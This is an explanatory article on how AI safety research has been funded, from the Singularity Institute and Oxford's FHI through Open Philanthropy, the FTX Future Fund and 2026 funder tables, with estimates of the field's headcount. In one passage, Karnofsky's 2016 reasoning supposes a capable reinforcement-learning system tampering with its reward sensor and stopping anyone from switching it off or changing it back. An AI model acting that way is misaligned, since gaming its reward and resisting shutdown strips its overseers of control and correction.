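# Funding AI safety research: how donors and researchers decide how much to invest

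## What AI safety research is and how its funding grew

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of it is technical and studies how the systems behave. This includes work on alignment, which means making a system pursue the aims its developers intend, and on keeping systems reliable in conditions their training didn't cover. The rest is governance research, which studies the rules and institutions under which companies and states build and use AI. Many of the people who began the field were concerned above all with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task. They thought a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

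AI safety funders pay for research and for field-building, which develops a field's people and institutions through means such as training, events and new organisations. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes field-building as a sequence: convince other practitioners that a topic deserves study, show that progress is possible, develop research agendas, set up organisations and, if all goes well, help direct money to the result. Many of the early donors and organisations had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the uses of money and time that do the most good.

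Money for AI safety research comes from philanthropy, AI companies, governments and individual donors. Philanthropic foundations and funds employ staff or part-time evaluators to choose grants. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own safety researchers and sometimes contribute to outside work. Governments run institutes and award research grants. Individual donors range from people who give small sums to the very rich, who can be hard to distinguish from philanthropies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, helped to fund a single institute's fundraiser in 2010. Since 2019 he has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on part-time recommenders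 to assess applicants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

### The Singularity Institute and its first donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, whose own history says the founding goal was to speed progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to that history, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem, more than a decade before anyone called it alignment. The tax filings suggest a less abrupt change. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the mission in the filings for 2000 to 2006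 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which combined the goal of building AI with concern about its character.

The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became its most prominent early donor. From December 2005 to February 2006 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, a limit the fundraiser reached, and he joined the board of advisors during the fundraiser. Thiel and later his foundation remained important to the institute's finances until 2015. Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered a similar match of up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. These were small sums even for a small charity. In 2009 the institute reported that two former employees had stolen $118,803, which was more than Thiel's first match.

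The donors' reasons for giving are harder to document than the amounts. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and Yudkowsky wrote at length on reasoning and AI, first on the group blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the community site he started in 2009. According to Timelines, several of the larger donors first came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction Yudkowsky published in instalments between 2010 and 2015. People outside this circle were harder to convince. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, published his reasons for not recommending the institute. Later that year the institute sold the Summit, and in 2013 it took its present name, cut back its public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky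 went on to lead, became a far larger donor than any of the early ones. It had given over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### Oxford and *Superintelligence*

The subject gained a base at a university in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, initially for three years. James Martin provided the first funding through the university's interdisciplinary Martin School, which is named after him. With extensions, this funding came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £200,000 a year. In its first years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director. It had to apply to academic funders for more money, and Sandberg, who worked there, recalls that staff sometimes researched less relevant topics just to pay the bills. The institute's first major project,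 with European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

AI was among the risks that most worried FHI's members, but it became a core part of their academic research only because of a book by Bostrom. In 2009 he began writing about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. An early draft circulated at a conference that FHI held in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, was one of the speakers. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The Martin School provided a second round of £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, under a programme on long-range technological change. Funding during the years when Bostrom wrote the book therefore came mostly from a university school with a broad interest in the future, and very little came from donors who had already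 concluded that AI was the main danger.

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. In it Bostrom argued that a system much more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal so effectively that nobody could correct it, and that people therefore needed to work out beforehand how to choose and install the goal. Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. The book probably doesn't explain all of the increase, since progress in machine learning was also drawing attention to AI in those years. Still, people in the effective altruism movement at the time believed the book had helped motivate the largest gift the field had yet received.

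### The Puerto Rico conference and the first grants competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then run entirely by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Elon Musk took part, and within days he had promised $10 million for a worldwide research programme aimed at keeping AI beneficial. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Musk advised, welcomed the gift on 15 January and said that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to work in economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). A week later Galef (2015) announced the donation on FLI's site in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*.

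FLI planned to distribute $6 million of the $10 million in a first open competition, with one category for research projects and another for new centres. Nearly 300 people applied. Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely because it was considering adding its own money, regarded this as the field's first formal request for proposals and the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. They concluded that with $6 million FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After the review panel met in late June, it settled on $1,186,000, the amount needed to fund every proposal the panel had rated among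 the strongest.

The extra money also solved a timing problem. Musk had required FLI to pay out his contribution evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. One-year and two-year projects would leave some of the later years' money unspent, so FLI could hardly spend the full budget unless it picked only three-year projects. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such condition. Its staff also asked some applicants to spread shorter projects over a longer period, and many agreed.

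On 1 July 2015, in *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) named 37 research teams that would share about $7 million over the following three years, an average of about $190,000 each. The winners included teams at Berkeley and Oxford studying how AI systems could learn people's preferences by observing them, and a researcher at MIRI studying how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of human control over autonomous weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. At the lower end, Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $49,310 from the competition for her project AI Impacts. With another $8,700 from FHI, that was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, plus a little for workshops and the website.

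Open Philanthropy thought well of the outcome but openly described its flaws. FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the sums hardly justified the effort, and several strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why deep learning was underrepresented among the winners relative to its importance in AI research. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, became the basis for the AI systems of the following decade. Open Philanthropy's staff also found fewer very strong proposals than FLI's early figures had led them to expect. They thought one reason was that FLI was helping them judge the applications while also raising money from them.

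Open Philanthropy did not claim to know whether the research itself would prove useful. It gave two reasons for the grant. The money would fund additional projects, and the field would benefit if the first competition went well and good academics did not come away discouraged. The second reason is a field-building argument, and a funder can accept it without much confidence in any single project.

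### Open Philanthropy's decision and its reasons

By then Open Philanthropy had begun to treat AI as a separate cause. The organisation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which Karnofsky had co-founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started in 2011. Its staff had first made a shallow investigation, a brief look at an area to decide whether it deserves more research. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they judged it plausible that people would develop systems this century that could perform many or even all human cognitive tasks. In March 2015 the organisation named AI risk a priority within its programme on global catastrophes, and in May 2016 it announced that AI would be a major priority for the whole organisation that year.

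The announcement introduced the term "transformative AI", which the field has used ever since. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could meet it without resembling a human mind, and arguments about transformative AI do not depend on any view of what intelligence is.

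Karnofsky set out his reasons the same month in a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He applied the tests that Open Philanthropy used for every cause: how important the problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much additional work could help.

On importance, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more with moderate confidence, and at 1% or more with high confidence. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but he worried about misuse by authoritarian governments or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursued a goal that its programmers had specified badly. His impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions. But he was reasoning in terms of expected value, multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability,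 and he thought the stakes were so much higher than in other causes that they more than made up for the low odds. The 20-year window also mattered, because philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, which makes 20 years a short time for a foundation. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI in that period was negligible, he would still have wanted to work on AI, but as a lower priority.

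The case that AI safety research was neglected rested on who else was working on it or funding it. A few organisations worked on it, most of them linked to effective altruism, and few of their staff had experience in mainstream machine learning. Academics had little career incentive to study the risks. Musk, the only other large private funder that Karnofsky knew of, had shifted his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

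Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether AI safety research was tractable. He had given weight to the argument that the methods behind transformative AI would differ so much from current ones that research done in advance would be wasted. He became less doubtful because he now thought there was a real chance that the technology would come within 20 years, which makes that argument much weaker, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that there were technical problems worth working on whatever the date. One of his examples concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari games with the score as its reward. A more capable system acting in the world might find that it could get the highest possible reward, and so formally solve the problem its designers set,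 by altering the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from switching it off or changing it back.

In the essay, Karnofsky also gave several reasons to doubt his conclusion. He granted that transformative AI might be more than a century away and that work on it could easily be futile. He thought a funder could do harm, for instance by encouraging alarmist press coverage that might lead to premature regulation, and he believed this had already happened to some degree. The bet he described was mostly of senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money, and he was not sure that Open Philanthropy would find any very large grants to make that year.

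Grants for AI safety research grew. The Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts Open Philanthropy's total for AI risk at about $7.5 million by that autumn. Of this, $5.5 million was to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, which people in the field still argue about.

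Most of the detailed research behind Open Philanthropy's view of AI came after its 2016 decision. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, writes that when he joined at the beginning of 2019, the organisation was setting up a team to investigate the beliefs that drove its choice of causes. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team and its colleagues produced long reports on when transformative AI might arrive, how quickly it might then improve, how it might affect economic growth and how it might lead to catastrophe. They aimed to let readers who did not trust Open Philanthropy follow the reasoning and object to it. This order of events matters when people cite the 2016 decision as evidence that the danger from AI is serious, because Karnofsky presented the decision at the time as a risk worth taking, based on conversations,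 a first survey of the field and his own estimate of the odds.

### The first academic centres

For its first seven years, FHI had almost no counterparts at other universities. In 2012 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started at Cambridge, with FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director. Three more centres opened in 2016. The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had close links to FHI, and the third was Russell's centre at Berkeley. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on AI governance, which grew into the institute's largest team.

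After ten years of lacking money, FHI ended up with more than it could spend on staff. Its researchers won $1.8 million in the FLI competition, and the European Research Council awarded a €2 million grant for work on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the combined contributions up to 2016 of the Martin School, private donors and Amlin, a reinsurance company that had paid for research on insurance models. FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, but a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process appointments and from 2020 froze both hiring and fundraising. Sandberg reports that it took 308 emails before FHI could use one small grant that the funder and the university had both approved. The governance team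 left in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg was a member of FHI, and the faculty would presumably describe the dispute differently.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety gained a second very large funder in February 2022, when the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including through work on AI safety. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had close ties to effective altruism. The fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Even the lower figure was more than 13 times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by the autumn of 2016.

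The FTX Future Fund also gave money in new ways. In its first public update, it described its main objective for 2022 as "bold and decisive tests of new funding models", and it tried two in its first months. One was an open call, to which anybody could apply. The other was regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to a number of people, called regrantors, who are free to decide which grants to make. Both models let a funder spend a great deal of money quickly without first hiring a large staff.

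The Future Fund lasted about nine months. In November 2022 FTX ran out of money to pay its customers and went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some recipients had made plans, and very likely hired people, expecting money that never arrived.

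Recipients who already had their money also faced a risk, that of having to return it. In a bankruptcy, the estate, which represents the people the company owes money, can try to recover payments the company made shortly before it failed, including gifts. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes an independent examiner, appointed by the court in 2024, who found that the estate had by then collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest gifts were not worth the cost of recovering, but Open Philanthropy's legal staff knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had still received a letter asking for it back.

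Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several of the main effective altruist organisations, settled with the FTX estate for $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, this equalled everything its British and American branches had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers in the field, also returned all its FTX funds. The estate recovered money from every sort of charity that FTX funded, so AI safety organisations must have repaid only part of the total. Effective Ventures also drew a wider lesson about concentration and began to turn its projects into independent organisations.

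### Public attention, government institutes and the expansion of 2025–26

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. MIRI credits the chatbot's success with making discussion of extinction risk much more widespread. In 2023, MIRI shifted much of its effort from research to informing the public and politicians. That March, FLI published an open letter in which it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some donors who became active at this time were new to the field. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to pool money from several donors and fill urgent gaps. The fund has since made more than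 150 grants.

Until November 2023, governments had paid for AI safety mainly through ordinary research grants, such as European Research Council funding for FHI. That month, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a public body with its own technical staff to test advanced models. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million to distribute. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and philanthropic funds among the project's backers, so a government body is distributing money from companies and private donors.

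Funding then grew much faster. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its main reasons for the increase are that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that it expects a wave of new donors and wants capable organisations to be ready for them. New money was already coming from other donors. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025, though the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is nearly 23 times the total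 shared by the 37 winners of the 2015 competition.

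## How many people and how much money the field has

AI safety researchers have no professional register, so counting them has to start from a list of organisations. Stephen McAleese made one count in 2022, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, and another in September 2025. He measured staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time workers as one. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he gives the results as about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 FTEs in 2025. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical work and 500 did other work, such as governance research, policy and advocacy.

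### How McAleese counted

For the 2025 count, McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for organisations, then visited their websites himself. He found about 70 technical organisations and between 45 and 49 others, depending on the version of his list. He estimated the FTEs at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research, and called the final numbers intuitive guesses. His guesses for technical staff range from one person at several groups to 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute, and include 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. His estimates for the technical organisations that were still active add up to 604 FTEs in one version and 620 in the other.

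To show how the field had grown, he gave each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since it was founded, then fitted a curve to the data. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in his data from 2010, its founding year. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with the number of FTEs growing by 21% a year and doubling about every three and a half years. The non-technical data fitted a straight line fairly well, though growth sped up around 2023.

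The growth rate taken from this curve is probably too low, though the 2025 total doesn't depend on the curve. If organisations start small, giving them their present size from the beginning makes the early years too high and the curve too flat. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI then. McAleese agreed that his figure for that year, about 50, was too high. In his 2022 model, each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, and the number of technical researchers rose by 28% a year. That model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% below the 620 he later counted.

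Comparing the two totals, by contrast, overstates the growth. Some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 is real, but McAleese's second count also included organisations that had existed in 2022 and that he had missed the first time. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept going up, and calculated that if this continued, the true figure for 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher than the published one. That adjustment is probably too large, because part of the upward revision came from the change in how McAleese modelled an organisation's early years.

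### Corrections and missing people

Readers who knew particular organisations corrected some of McAleese's guesses. A member of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with McAleese's 10, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks McAleese had in mind. The table listed Apart Research, which runs research events, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, which McAleese said was a mistake.

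Similar objections had come up in 2022 in the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, where McAleese cut his figure for the forecasting group Epoch from 10 to 4 after a reader objected. Someone in the same discussion claimed that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. The 2025 list gives it 20 FTEs. Without a shared rule for which staff at a broad policy institute count, two careful people could easily differ by a factor of two or more.

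These corrections partly cancel out. A bigger problem is the people missing from the list, many of whom are academics. The Berkeley researcher argued that McAleese had estimated only the number of people at AI safety organisations, and that much safety research happens in places that don't use that label. He also noted that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted the point about academics, and gave the example of a researcher who spends half the week testing language models on benchmarks and the other half on alignment methods. His figures don't count such researchers. In the comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he says he suspects that academic work has grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher.

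The other large gap is at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked four of them for staff figures. When they declined, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate based on LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's republication of her column, reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none of them provided an alternative figure.

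Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times as many as McAleese had counted six months earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions. McAleese counted teams that worked full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Glass.ai also included people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Glass.ai counted 373 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while McAleese listed about 105 technical and policy staff there. Using the higher figure would raise McAleese's total for 2025 by about a quarter.

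Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. McAleese's growth rates, 21% for technical staff and roughly 30% for the rest, would take the total to about 1,400. But he estimated those rates before the large increase in funding in 2026, so they are a weak guide to that year.

### The main funders

Money is easier to count than people, because many funders publish their grants. Manifund, an online grants platform that is also one of the funders, keeps a table of the main sources of AI safety money. The table below gives its figures in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026. The totals are simple sums of the rows.

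| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Estimate; no grant list published |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | Its own upper limit |
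| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | not given | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round for several donors | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Estimate; awards not announced |
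| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | 11 | Grants to date, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, started by the German investor Jan Beckers | not given | 10 | Share of a pledge lasting several years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants to date, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 | Estimate |
| **Total** | **about 570** | **about 1,850** | |

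On these figures, giving more than tripled from 2025 to 2026. Funders have already granted most of the money in the 2025 column, but hardly any of the money in the 2026 column. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has published its recommendations, and BlueDot and Manifund report running totals. Most of the other 2026 entries, including the four largest, are forecasts, targets or estimates.

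Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is among the least certain estimates. Manifund based it on the foundation's statement in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", with more to come. The programme covers protection against biological and cyber attacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models, so some of the money would fall outside a narrow definition of AI safety. It is also unclear how much grantees have received. Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

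The estimate for Longview depends heavily on the method. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of one year to $266 million the following June. In an earlier edition of the bulletin, Manifund doubled that increase to get about $354 million for a full year. The current figure of $200 million is the amount Longview said in hiring materials that it aimed to move in 2026. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling, and it covers all the group's interests, including animal welfare.

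The 2025 total is too low because two entries are missing. Astralis said it had raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that may fall in 2025. The foundation behind the GTR fund has supported AI safety groups since 2023 but publishes no annual totals. BlueDot's entry rounds to zero because its 17 grants in 2025 were worth $9,516 in total. Even if all of Astralis's $30 million fell in 2025, the 2026 total would still be about three times the 2025 total.

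Some money appears in two rows because one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $2.77 million through Manifund between January and the start of November 2026. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August, most of its remaining money went to Lightcone Commons and the rest to the Transformative AI Fund. These overlaps come to less than $20 million in 2026, or about 1% of the total, even if we count all of BlueDot's grants as Coefficient Giving's money.

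Manifund's table also leaves out some funders. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants totalling $7.08 million in 2025, more than Manifund gave. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers grants of up to $3 million but publishes no annual total. The table therefore covers the largest and best-documented funders, and a total that included every donor would be higher.

Manifund's second product, Trace, is a database built from individual grants. *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026 with $2.8 billion in AI safety funding across all years, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Software assigns most of the cause labels, and for funders that don't report their donations, Manifund's *Trace* (2026) uses what its makers call "best guesses". Its figures can differ from the bulletin's. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, the database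 lists $25 million and the bulletin lists $40 million.

### Why Coefficient Giving's total varies

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected money in 2026, so how it classifies its grants matters more than any other entry in the table. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 comes from Coefficient Giving's public database and combines $324.3 million from a fund for transformative AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Adding the second fund includes AI grants that would otherwise be missed, but it could also count work on other risks. The second fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million in the two weeks to 1 October 2026, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

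Coefficient Giving itself reports a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, which it describes as covering technical AI safety, security and field-building. That description doesn't mention policy work, which it also funds, so its spending on AI safety in the broad sense may be higher. Biosecurity funding is separate and came to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

Manifund's row therefore compares the database's total for 2025 with Coefficient Giving's own forecast for 2026. Using Coefficient Giving's own figures for both years lowers the 2025 total for all funders to about $510 million and makes the increase in 2026 closer to 3.6 times than 3.3.

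Using the database for both years would be much worse. When Manifund checked, it listed only $287 million for 2026 across the two funds, yet Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. Several of the year's biggest grants were missing, including the $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical lab in California. The database therefore made it look as if Coefficient Giving was cutting back in a year when it expected to almost triple its giving.

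These figures also record promises, and recipients may spend the money over several years. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch covers three. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, the organisations it supports may spend much of it in 2027 and later. Recipients can struggle to spend a large grant at all, as the Future of Humanity Institute did after 2018.

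Coefficient Giving has also begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, according to the Against Malaria Foundation, which will receive the shares. An investment in a company that makes safety tools could reasonably count as safety funding, although it isn't a grant.

Earlier estimates of the field's spending are hard to compare with these numbers. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects several, including one by the Centre for Effective Altruism of about $9 million for 2017 and one by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of about $40 million for 2019. The 2019 figure covers only spending by the effective altruism movement and relies on Open Philanthropy's grants database. Spending has grown since then by far more than differing definitions could explain, but a precise growth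 rate calculated from these estimates wouldn't mean much.

### Government money

Manifund's table has no row for governments, which employ about 12% of the FTEs in McAleese's count. He listed 75 at the AI Security Institute, 50 at the European Union's AI Office, 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and one at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Public budgets pay for these bodies' salaries and computing, so a list of philanthropic grants doesn't include that spending.

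Public bodies also pay for outside research, often together with companies and foundations. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of at least £27 million. Its backers haven't published how much each of them gave, so it's impossible to say how much is government money. ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a call for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact, offering up to $10 million in total.

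Two US federal agencies, the defence agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Manifund reports awards of about $1.5 million for one year of work. That is generous for a university team and nearly eight times the average award in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, but philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving now make single grants many times larger.

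### What AI companies spend on safety

No frontier AI company publishes a figure for what it spends on safety. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. Mint notes that the team was disbanded within a year. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* looks at publications instead. It uses a language model to estimate, from titles, the probability that each of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers is about safety. This can show what companies choose to publish but not what they spend, because a short post may have cost more than a long paper and some research is never published.

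The money companies give to outsiders is easier to trace. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They and several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, put in a little over $10 million. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them. The forum has announced no new recipients in 2026, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

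Some companies give resources instead of cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. By Nvidia's valuation that is $50 million a year, which would put Nvidia among the larger funders in the table. But researchers can't use computing to pay salaries, and it may cost Nvidia much less than the stated value.

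All this makes it hard to combine the money and the headcount. Dividing the $570 million for 2025 by McAleese's 1,100 FTEs gives about $500,000 per FTE, but that figure isn't a reliable guide to how well funded the field is. Companies and governments employ roughly a fifth of the people he counted, mostly at their own expense. Grants also pay for computing, events and training, and for academics who aren't on his list.

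### Safety funding and the cost of AI computing

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which covers the company's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026. At that rate, the $1.85 billion that all 13 funders expect to give in 2026 would cover Anthropic's computing and infrastructure for about 37 days, and the AI Safety Fund's $10 million would cover about five hours.

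Anthropic's computing costs have also grown faster than safety funding. They were $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, so they nearly quadrupled in a year, while the funders' total rose by a factor of 3.3, or 3.6 with Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025. A few more accurate entries in the funder table could remove this difference in growth, but not the difference in size between Anthropic's computing costs and safety funding. Anthropic is also only one of the companies building frontier models.

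Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year until then. A New York Times tally, cited by The Indian Express, comes to as much as $807 billion over the coming decade, but some of the agreements it includes are conditional, so Anthropic may pay less.

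Much of this computing serves paying customers, so it is a poor measure of what Anthropic spends on making its models more capable. Some of it also runs the company's safety experiments, which the filing's computing total doesn't list separately.

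## How much society should spend on reducing AI risk

Funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. One way to judge whether that is the right amount is to estimate what people would pay to avoid the risk, as governments do when they write safety rules. US agencies value each life saved at $10 million or more. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person protected.

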